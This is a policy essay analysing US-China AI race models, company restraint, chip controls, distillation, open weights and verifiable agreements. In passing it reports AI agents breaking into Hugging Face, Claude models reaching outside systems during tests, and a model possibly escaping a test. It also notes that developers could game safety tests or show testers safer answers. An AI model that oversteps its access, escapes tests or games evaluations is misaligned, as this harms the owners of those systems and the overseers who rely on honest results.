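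A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1, if another team succeeds first. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

A shared profit motive does not guarantee low enmity. If the market rewards only the first company to arrive, competitors have an enmity close to 1 even if their executives are friends. Enmity is lower if the winner has to share its revenue or if the companies own parts of each other. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and they suggest doing so by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

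Two other changes have less predictable effects. The table uses the model's formulas to show the probability of disaster in five cases when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
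| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

A race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has an average chance of winning, and so an average amount to lose by being careless. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks. If all teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks when another team is close behind.

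Publishing everyone's capability can lower or raise the risk, compared with each competitor knowing only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and little difference in skill, it lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. With an enmity of 1 and a wider range of skill, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because each has more competitors to beat. The exception, in the last two rows, is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than recklessness. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five.

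Jeffrey Ding cites this exception in ChinAI to question Anthropic's claim that a large American lead would make AI safer. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. When capabilities are public, the model supports Anthropic's claim, because the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.6. This supports the claim only if the second team is Chinese and not another American company.

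The model leaves out agreements altogether. Each team chooses its safety level once, and nobody can pause, watch the others or punish a cheat.

### Newer models of a slowdown

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

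In the main case studied, where companies respond to the current state of the race, racing is the only stable outcome if the risk is low. If the risk is moderate, the companies may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is. Profit-seeking companies can therefore restrain themselves without a government if the danger to their own profits is large enough.

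The moderate case is an assurance game, and the gains at stake can be small. In one example, a leader facing a competitor that would always race earned only about 1.5% more by racing immediately than by waiting for the competitor to catch up.

In the simple example above, racing stayed stable however large the loss, because the whole loss occurred as soon as either side raced. Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk result differs because the danger in their model depends on the most advanced AI in existence, so a leader that stops reduces the danger until the follower catches up. Their model seems closer to the position of the leading American companies. If they all paused, the immediate danger would fall even if Chinese developers continued, though perhaps only for a few months.

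Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can keep new AI systems hidden for longer, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they did not build their model for governments.

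Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between restraint by one company and a rule for all of them. In the model, three identical developers compete during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier gives a developer a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three.

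| | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule | Differs between developers | 57% |
| All choose freely, but arriving early wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's pace | 69 months | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves 27% of what the common rule does, because the other two cut capability research only from 50% of their compute to 35%.

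Racing developers hurry mainly because they could win the prize. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the accumulated risk by at least 8.3 points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule. The chance to win the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference, and ignoring the danger to the other two developers accounts for another 0.5.

These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and made the prize just attractive enough for developers to put half their compute into research. The model therefore shows how strong the commercial incentive would have to be to explain such a race, but doesn't establish that the incentive is that strong. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the prize explains 44% of the extra danger on average, down from 65%. The model also leaves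 out what developers earn from customers along the way, which could make waiting more or less attractive.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed. Suppose the accord made every developer raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the developers would race harder because each month's delay would now benefit them less. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

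*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about two countries, finds that similarity can make an agreement harder to keep. The follower starts six months behind and gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less to learn and needs twelve months to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, so deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Two countries with the same motives and resources would have the least time to respond to a secret advance.

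### When companies held back alone

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI slowed down before other companies did, which no company would do if AI development were a simple prisoner's dilemma. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Altman told employees the company might go further, possibly together with other developers, though he admitted that some might refuse.

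Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up the release while Anthropic and Google were selling competing models.

These decisions look less surprising when the company would bear most of the loss. A model that deceives customers or exceeds its instructions damages the reputation of the company that sold it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI and not its competitors. In an accident like that, a company's share of the loss may be much higher than 10%, and it has a commercial reason to be careful whatever others do. Altman gave a similar reason. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that pacing would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain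 confidence in American companies.

OpenAI's restraint was also limited. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, within weeks of pausing parts of its development, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company was willing to delay particular projects by weeks or months, but that is weak evidence that it would stop training better models for a year while others continued.

In a policy first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. It changed that pledge in early 2026 and no longer promises to stop on its own. The pause it proposed in June also depended on others stopping.

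An assurance game would explain both steps. A company that wants restraint but doesn't trust its competitors would avoid limiting itself alone and ask for a rule that limits everyone. But a company with no intention of slowing down could do the same, since it would lose nothing by proposing a rule it expected others to reject. To tell the two apart, someone would have to offer Anthropic a binding limit that its competitors had already accepted, and nobody has done so.

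Anthropic's two-month postponement of its next training run is better evidence of willingness to slow down, because the company did not wait for anyone else.

### Competitors in the same country

Models of a US-China race often treat each country as a single player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does this but acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states.

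The simplification matters because much of the pressure on companies comes from rivals in their own country. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. In China, Moonshot's new model sent Z.ai's shares down in July. If Beijing and Washington agreed to slow down, each would still have to stop its own companies from racing each other.

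The number of competitors might matter a lot. In Gan's first model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each additional competitor is another company whose customers the others can take. An agreement that covered only the largest developer in each country would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

Races between companies within one country should be easier to stop than the race between the two countries. A government can fine its own companies, inspect them and compel them to testify, so it can change their incentives directly. A domestic limit could also show the other country that the government can enforce its promises. But foreign developers could catch up while the limit applied, so a government might adopt one only if the other country did the same.

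American companies may not be free to arrange a slowdown among themselves. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially those to fix prices or limit output, and a promise not to release better models could look like a limit on output. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether the industry could legally coordinate a slowdown, and Free Press Journal reports that even serious cooperation on safety might break antitrust law.

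Antitrust law allows some cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan suggests separating limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards.

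A common rule that slows development might appeal to companies because it could protect every developer's profits. Antitrust officials would distrust it for the same reason, since customers may pay more for older models. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the market. A developer that wanted a cartel could propose the same limit on training as one that feared a catastrophe.

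A law would avoid part of this problem, since companies that obey the same law are not colluding. Lawmakers could limit dangerous training while leaving companies free to compete on price, and could apply the limit to new companies as well as established ones. This is another reason for governments, rather than developers, to make an agreement.

### What safety testing costs

Some measures may cost so little that they require hardly any agreement. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of proposed American safety rules. The rules would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons.

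Alexander started from two non-profits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, whose annual budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would probably cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for stricter rules that might follow, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

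At the time, he estimated the American advantage in compute at ten to one and equated it with a lead of one to two years. Extra costs of 2% would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one. On that basis, the rules would shorten the American lead by roughly three to six days.

The estimate is rough, and its largest part rests on what a few employees told him. But even if it were too low by a factor of five, the delay would be no more than about a month. That would matter more now than when he wrote, because the gap is only about three months. Finding out whether a model is dangerous would still be worth the delay, so fear of losing to China is a poor reason to reject rules of this kind.

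Alexander's figures cover the cost of running the tests, but not what a company loses when a model fails them. OpenAI lost a planned release when GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, and a failure that took six months to correct would cost far more than 2% of a training budget. A developer that expects its competitors to ignore bad results has a reason to ignore its own, or to design tests that its models will pass. Governments could require testing without an international agreement and put their companies at little disadvantage. It would be much harder to make a company act on the results if its foreign competitors didn't have to.

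## How do chip controls, copied models and open weights affect an agreement?

Chinese developers use American chips when they can get them, and many publish their models for anyone to download. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training on the answers of American models. According to Asia Times, the chip controls pushed companies such as DeepSeek towards distillation because it needs less expensive hardware. American officials then responded to the distillation by threatening more restrictions.

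### Chip controls since 2022

In 2019, the US government stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. It banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022, and in October 2023 it extended the ASML ban to some less advanced machines.

The United States has repeatedly tightened and loosened its export controls since the start of 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In September it restricted exports to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, but in November it suspended that restriction for a year. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025)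 calls the suspension a key American concession in the trade truce with China.

The administration hesitated again in June 2026. According to a Reuters report cited in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), it had prepared to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist called the Entity List, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

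Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had got around the controls by using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand (Park, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). A new rule on remote use of chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

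According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Compute is significant above 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power used in export law. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. For comparison, Z.ai serves its customers with more than 100,000 Chinese chips, though each is weaker than an H100.

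Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across linked data centres. Those that already provide Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers there.

Moonshot responded within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. The cancelled deal is better evidence that the rule matters than this forecast is, because Moonshot would benefit if Washington relaxed the rule and so has a reason to exaggerate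 the harm.

### Would an American lead in chips help?

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives American developers time to be careful. Suppose American companies are three months ahead and stop training better models. If Chinese companies keep their usual pace, they catch up in three months. If losing rented chips halves that pace, they need six. Time between releases is only a rough guide to progress, but in this example the controls would double how long American companies could pause before losing their lead. They might not use the time for safety, because they also compete with each other.

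China's disadvantage in chips could last for years. Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that the rest of the world has access to 10 to 13 times as much compute as China. In CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, he expects that ratio to hold for another five years, because analysts can count the factories and machines that will make the chips. The gap in models has been much less stable. By his rough estimates, Chinese models were 18 months behind when ChatGPT came out in 2022 and about six months behind in July 2026.

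The controls also give Washington something to offer, since China wants them lifted. But the offer is useful only if Washington would relax them in return for Chinese restraint. According to Fudan University, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants to tighten the controls even while the two governments talk about safety. If that is the policy, China cannot get the controls eased by cooperating.

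Many Chinese commentators assume that it is. Before the September summit, the columnist Chen Xia predicted in Asia Times that the United States would refuse to compromise on chips and that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". That was close to what happened. Chen also expected the policy of containing China to become more obvious after the American elections on 3 November, and the Commerce Department announced the new rule 12 days later. The timing may have had another cause. Morrison Foerster notes that people expected Congress to scrutinize how advanced chips were reaching China.

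If Chinese officials believe that Washington wants to keep China behind, they will find it hard to tell a safety proposal from another chip control, because both would slow Chinese companies down. Chen accuses the United States of using the talks to write global rules that would leave other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which will eventually reduce the value of any American offer. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 entirely on Chinese hardware, according to Tom's Hardware, and Huawei claims that 1,000 of its chips handled a later stage of training for DeepSeek V4. Chinese chips still trail Nvidia's. Beijing has already limited imports of Nvidia's H200, although DeepSeek was willing to pay several times the foreign price for Nvidia servers. Chinese companies would therefore value access to American chips more than their government does, but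 the government would negotiate any agreement.

Rented compute may be the best thing Washington has to trade. Chips already in China are very hard to take back, but a data centre operator outside China could cut off a Chinese customer within hours if China broke an agreement. The November rule restricted this access without any publicly known Chinese concession in return. Because the rule works through licences, American officials could still offer to restore some access.

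### What American companies say about copying

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of gaining access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September the company had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, the largest of which was Alibaba's.

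| Developer | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 (for May to July) | More than 151 million |

Anthropic says Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then trained the Qwen models on the results. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

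Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But Google and OpenAI have made similar complaints, and the three American rivals now share information about distillation through an industry group, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

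The US government took up the issue in April 2026, when the White House promised in a memo to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. In a post reproduced by PC Watch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions.

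### The Chinese reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the claims had no evidence or legal basis, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them.

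The ministry's point about timing is somewhat persuasive for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and the US government had it withdrawn for most of the rest of that month. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so it could have trained on Fable's answers for a few weeks at most, near the end of K3's development. The same argument doesn't apply to the February accusations, which concerned older Claude models.

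Fudan University cites the American coding company Cursor as evidence of a double standard. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after programmers found the Chinese model's name in the software. The comparison is imperfect, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic prohibits what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing. The law is also less clear than either side suggests, since, as Fudan University notes, no clear precedent settles whether training on a competitor's outputs violates that competitor's intellectual property.

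Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying. Fudan University replies that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks but can't pass on the teacher's design or the methods that make it cheap to run. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published advances in both. These positions are compatible, since a company can invent an efficient design and still use Claude's answers to teach its model to write software.

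The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much each company gained. DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February report. Anthropic's experiments suggest that far fewer exchanges than these companies collected can improve a model substantially.

The clearest test of how much Chinese progress depends on copying would be to stop it, but Uren doubts that Washington can. Chinese students, professors and programmers already buy access to Claude from resellers, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers record their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. Closing one developer's accounts would not stop resellers from selling ordinary users' conversations as training data.

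### How copying affects a pause

Cheap copying reduces the reward for being first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until competitors match it. With a twelve-month lead, the developer makes a $2 billion profit. If copying shortens the lead to four months, the developer loses $6 billion. A company that expected this would have less reason to pay for the next model, so copying could slow the race without any agreement.

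Copying could also lead companies to keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not available to the general public. A company that uses its strongest model only internally still gets help with its research and gives competitors nothing to copy. Outsiders would then know less about what the leading developers can do.

A pause by one company achieves less when others can copy its models. If Anthropic stopped training but continued to sell Claude, Chinese developers could train their own models on Claude's answers and catch up faster. Anthropic would also lose some of the safety benefit, because the safeguards it builds into Claude do not carry over to a copy.

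However, a developer that relies on copying would run short of new material once it caught up. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the less likely Chinese developers are to overtake American companies during a pause. So when American officials blame distillation for China's success, they weaken their own warning that China would race ahead if America paused. If Chinese developers can advance by themselves, that warning is more convincing, but stopping distillation would achieve less.

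Distillation is also awkward to negotiate over. Beijing denies that its companies do it improperly, so it can hardly offer to make them stop.

### Why open models make a pause leak

A company can withdraw a closed model. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, including those it employed, after officials learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could do this because the model runs on computers it controls. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3 now that its weights are public, even if Beijing ordered it to. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them and retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

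Amodei argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the developer of an open model can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see this lack of control as an advantage, because no single company can decide who uses them.

Moonshot announced K3 about a month after the order on Fable, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, and described its performance as close to Fable's. Anthropic was selling Fable again by then. If officials had kept Fable off the market for longer, customers could soon have switched to a similar model that no government can withdraw.

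A company outside the agreement could undermine a pause that covered only the leading companies. Schneider says 15 to 20 Chinese companies are building models, including the food delivery company Meituan. If one of them stayed out and published a stronger model, every other company could build on it. Dangerous abilities would then spread even though the members had given up revenue to pause.

Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Schneider for CFR, concludes that developers should slow down in every country or in none. If only American companies slow down, he argues, the threat from Chinese open models keeps growing while American defences do not improve. Schneider replies that a lead still helps, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get one as good.

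Mallaby's argument goes too far, since a pause in training would not stop anyone from using existing models for defence. Mozilla, for example, could keep using Mythos to repair Firefox. That advantage would last only until an open model caught up, which Epoch AI estimated in October takes six to seven months in cybersecurity. The gap could be shorter, since Z.ai claimed in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 on one important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

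### Are limits on open models a form of protection?

Chinese open models take business from American companies. Mallaby compares them with the chip controls because free Chinese models slow American developers by reducing their profits, much as Washington slows Chinese developers by withholding hardware. A limit on open models would therefore protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and take away one of the main ways Chinese companies attract users.

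David Sacks and other American critics have the same suspicion. Many smaller American companies depend on Chinese models, and the Chinese commerce ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that losing access would be a big problem for researchers, who can examine and modify open models more freely. Supporters of open models also fear that a crackdown on distillation would affect models that companies developed independently.

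Amodei's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, because a published model would be just as hard to recall if Anthropic sold nothing. But it affects what China is likely to accept. A ban on open weights would badly hurt Chinese developers and have little effect on American ones, which mostly sell closed models. A limit on dangerous abilities in both open and closed models would be harder to dismiss as protectionism.

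Beijing may also change its mind about open models. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping supported openness but added that AI should be safe and controllable, which Schneider thinks left him room to change policy. Schneider points out that the Trump administration had shown little interest in safety before Anthropic announced Mythos, but began to restrict American models soon afterward. Chinese officials might react similarly to a Chinese model with the same hacking skills, especially if their opponents at home could download it. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest recent model closed suggest that some companies are already more cautious.

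### The leader and the follower want different freezes

Two governments could agree to "freeze" AI and still disagree about what should stop. The versions below would all limit development but would leave the companies in very different positions.

| Type of freeze | Effect on American developers | Effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops training better models now | They keep their lead | They stay behind |
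| Nobody may exceed today's best model | They wait while others catch up | They can keep improving until they draw level |
| Nobody may add more chips | They keep far more compute | They cannot close the gap in compute |
| Each country gets the same amount of compute | They must leave many chips unused | They lose little or nothing |

American companies would prefer an agreement that stops everyone now or stops the adding of chips, while Chinese companies would prefer a common ceiling on ability or equal compute. Each side could sincerely want a slowdown and still suspect the other of using the agreement's wording to get ahead.

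The money at stake makes this harder. Schneider suggests, as a rough guess, that the difference between first and second place could be worth $250 billion in a company's market value. Equal compute would be particularly expensive for a company such as Anthropic, which has committed to spending almost $900 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and would still have to pay for computers it could not use.

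A ceiling at today's best level seems the easiest of the four to defend as a safety measure. It would stop the most capable models from becoming more dangerous without requiring Chinese companies to stay behind forever. American companies would lose their lead in about three months at the recent pace, or later if chip controls slowed the Chinese companies. They might accept that if they believed the danger was serious, or if China offered something in return, such as limits on publishing the weights of models near the ceiling. Under those limits, Chinese companies could still publish weaker models.

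### Bargaining over AI together with trade

Because trade negotiators run the AI talks, either government could offer a trade concession in return for restraint in AI. China has a valuable one because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in electric motors, weapons and electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on them, shortly after Washington restricted companies owned by blacklisted firms. Both governments suspended their new controls under the trade truce.

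In that exchange, Washington used an export concession to calm the trade dispute. While the concession remained in force, Washington could not offer it again in return for restraint in AI. China could not count on it for long either, because the suspension lasted only a year. A Chinese company that slowed its research in exchange for temporary access to chips might lose that access and end up further behind.

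Linkage also means a quarrel over one subject can disrupt another. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning AI talks, and Kratsios accused Moonshot the next day. Yu (2026) warned of the danger to those talks in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. The commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against sanctions and asked for more dialogue on AI in the same statement. The September summit went ahead, as did the Shenzhen meeting after the new chip rule. The talks have survived these disputes so far, perhaps because they require little of either government. An agreement that cost companies billions of dollars would give both governments more reason to leave after a quarrel.

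The dispute over Taiwan, which halted arms-control talks in 2024, is harder to include in any exchange. Negotiators can set a tariff at 10% or 20%, but neither government treats Taiwan's future as something it can divide. If China made cooperation on AI safety depend on concessions over Taiwan, the two governments would probably reach no agreement on either.

The officials who want to discuss safety are also restricting Chinese access to chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Bessent leads both the Treasury and the AI talks, so he is well placed to offer chip licences in return for restraint. But Chinese negotiators also have good reason to see his safety proposals and his chip controls as one policy.

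An agreement would also depend on other countries, because a slowdown could fail if developers moved their training to data centres in places such as Malaysia or Brazil. The two governments would need those countries to apply the same limits, which will be harder to arrange if the countries have had to take sides. China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, and Reuters reported in August that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between American and Chinese AI systems.

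## Which agreements could be checked, and what would they cost the companies?

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to measures that cost their companies almost nothing. Executives, scientists and other governments have proposed much stronger measures, up to a halt in large training runs. The more revenue an agreement would take from a developer, the more that developer could gain by breaking it, so costlier agreements need better checks.

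According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements that every country could accept, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone.

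Amodei and Sam Altman also promised the council that their companies would delay new models if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that both companies had released models since first calling for a slower pace. Outsiders can't check the promise, because each company decides for itself what counts as a threat.

The table lists seven possible agreements, from least to most expensive for the companies. The costs are rough judgements based on how the companies earn money.

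| Agreement | What companies would lose | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of AI incidents | Almost nothing | Victims or employees reveal an incident |
| Keep humans in charge of major military decisions | Some defence sales | Perhaps only in a war |
| No AI help with biological weapons | Little, but more for open-weight developers | Tests of public models |
| Shared methods of testing | The cost of testing, and releases that fail | Others repeat the tests |
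| Security for model weights | Security costs, and some open releases | A theft, or reports from staff |
| Limits on AI that improves itself | Faster progress and the revenue from it | Mostly reports from staff |
| A cap or pause on large training runs | Much of their expected growth | Chip records, power use, inspections and staff |

### Accidents, military decisions and biological weapons

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September. Altman asked the Security Council for a broader system, with "accurate and speedy" reports and secure channels for companies as well as governments. Britain has a similar plan. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The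 US government has asked the G20 to leave AI alone, so Britain may struggle to get American support.

A warning might embarrass a developer or reveal a secret, but the developer would lose few sales. A developer that gave no warning would be caught only if someone else noticed the incident. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases from the summer of 2026 in which Claude models reached other organizations' real systems during tests. The owners of those systems might have discovered this themselves. If a model escaped a test but stayed inside its developer's network, only employees would know. Each government would want detailed reports from the other, and would probably have to give equally detailed ones in return.

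A rule that humans must make all major military decisions, not only nuclear ones, could reduce demand for autonomous weapons. That would matter more to defence contractors than to OpenAI or DeepSeek. A violation could stay hidden inside a command system until a war. Each army would also want to keep its own fast automatic defences while the other accepted strict limits.

Other nuclear powers could undermine such a rule. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and warn that weaker states might find automation attractive if they were losing ground.

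Amodei's first choice for a small agreement was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The American and Chinese governments both have reason to want one. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says the Chinese participants also worry about terrorists using AI in this way. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his administration would help enforce the existing treaty against biological weapons with "an AI verification system" (Fluegel 2025). That plan would use AI to look for weapons rather than restrict AI, but it is a rare case of this administration proposing international checks.

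Companies would lose little revenue from the ban itself, but separating weapons work from useful biology would be difficult. On the day Amodei spoke, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with features like those of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Drug companies might pay well for a model that can do such work, and some of the same skills could help someone make a weapon.

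The ban would be harder on open-weight developers, because users can remove their models' safeguards. These developers might have to leave dangerous material out of the training data or keep their strongest models closed. China would probably want a guarantee that the ban would not grow into a general ban on open models. Pakistan, a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

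Testers in either country could check a public model by asking it for dangerous help. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a dishonest developer might recognize the testers and give them safer answers, and tests of public products reveal nothing about models that people use in secret. A military laboratory could therefore break the ban with its own model without failing a test.

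### Testing and security

Bessent wanted the two governments to exchange good practice on testing, and Altman asked for international standards. Scott Alexander estimates that testing is cheap, but a failed test can stop a company from releasing a model. Each side could repeat the other's tests on public models, so false results would be fairly easy to expose. American officials would probably ask Chinese developers to publish more results, and Chinese officials might ask for tests of the strong models that American companies keep private.

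Both sides would still have to agree on what the results mean. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a model scores below a limit even if that limit did nothing to make people safer.

An agreement on security would require developers to protect the weights of their most dangerous models from theft. Both countries would benefit if criminals couldn't steal them. A developer of closed models would spend more on security but would not lose sales. An open-weight developer can't protect a model it gives away, so the agreement would stop it from publishing its most dangerous models.

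Employees could report whether their company followed security rules that affected their daily work. A promise by governments not to steal model weights would be much harder to check. Edelman recalls that President Obama raised Chinese hacking and intellectual property theft with Xi Jinping, and that relations on the subject remained tense. American companies have more to lose from theft, so China could ask for something in return, such as chips.

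### Limits on research and training

In Beijing in 2024, scientists proposed a red line on AI self-improvement. A strict version would disrupt the plans of Anthropic and Z.ai, though both companies could still sell their existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a wider ban, under which researchers would have to stop frontier research but could continue to serve customers.

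Research is harder to monitor than a large training run because an experiment may need few chips. Investigators would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. These methods would weaken as AI did more of the research, since fewer people would know about a violation.

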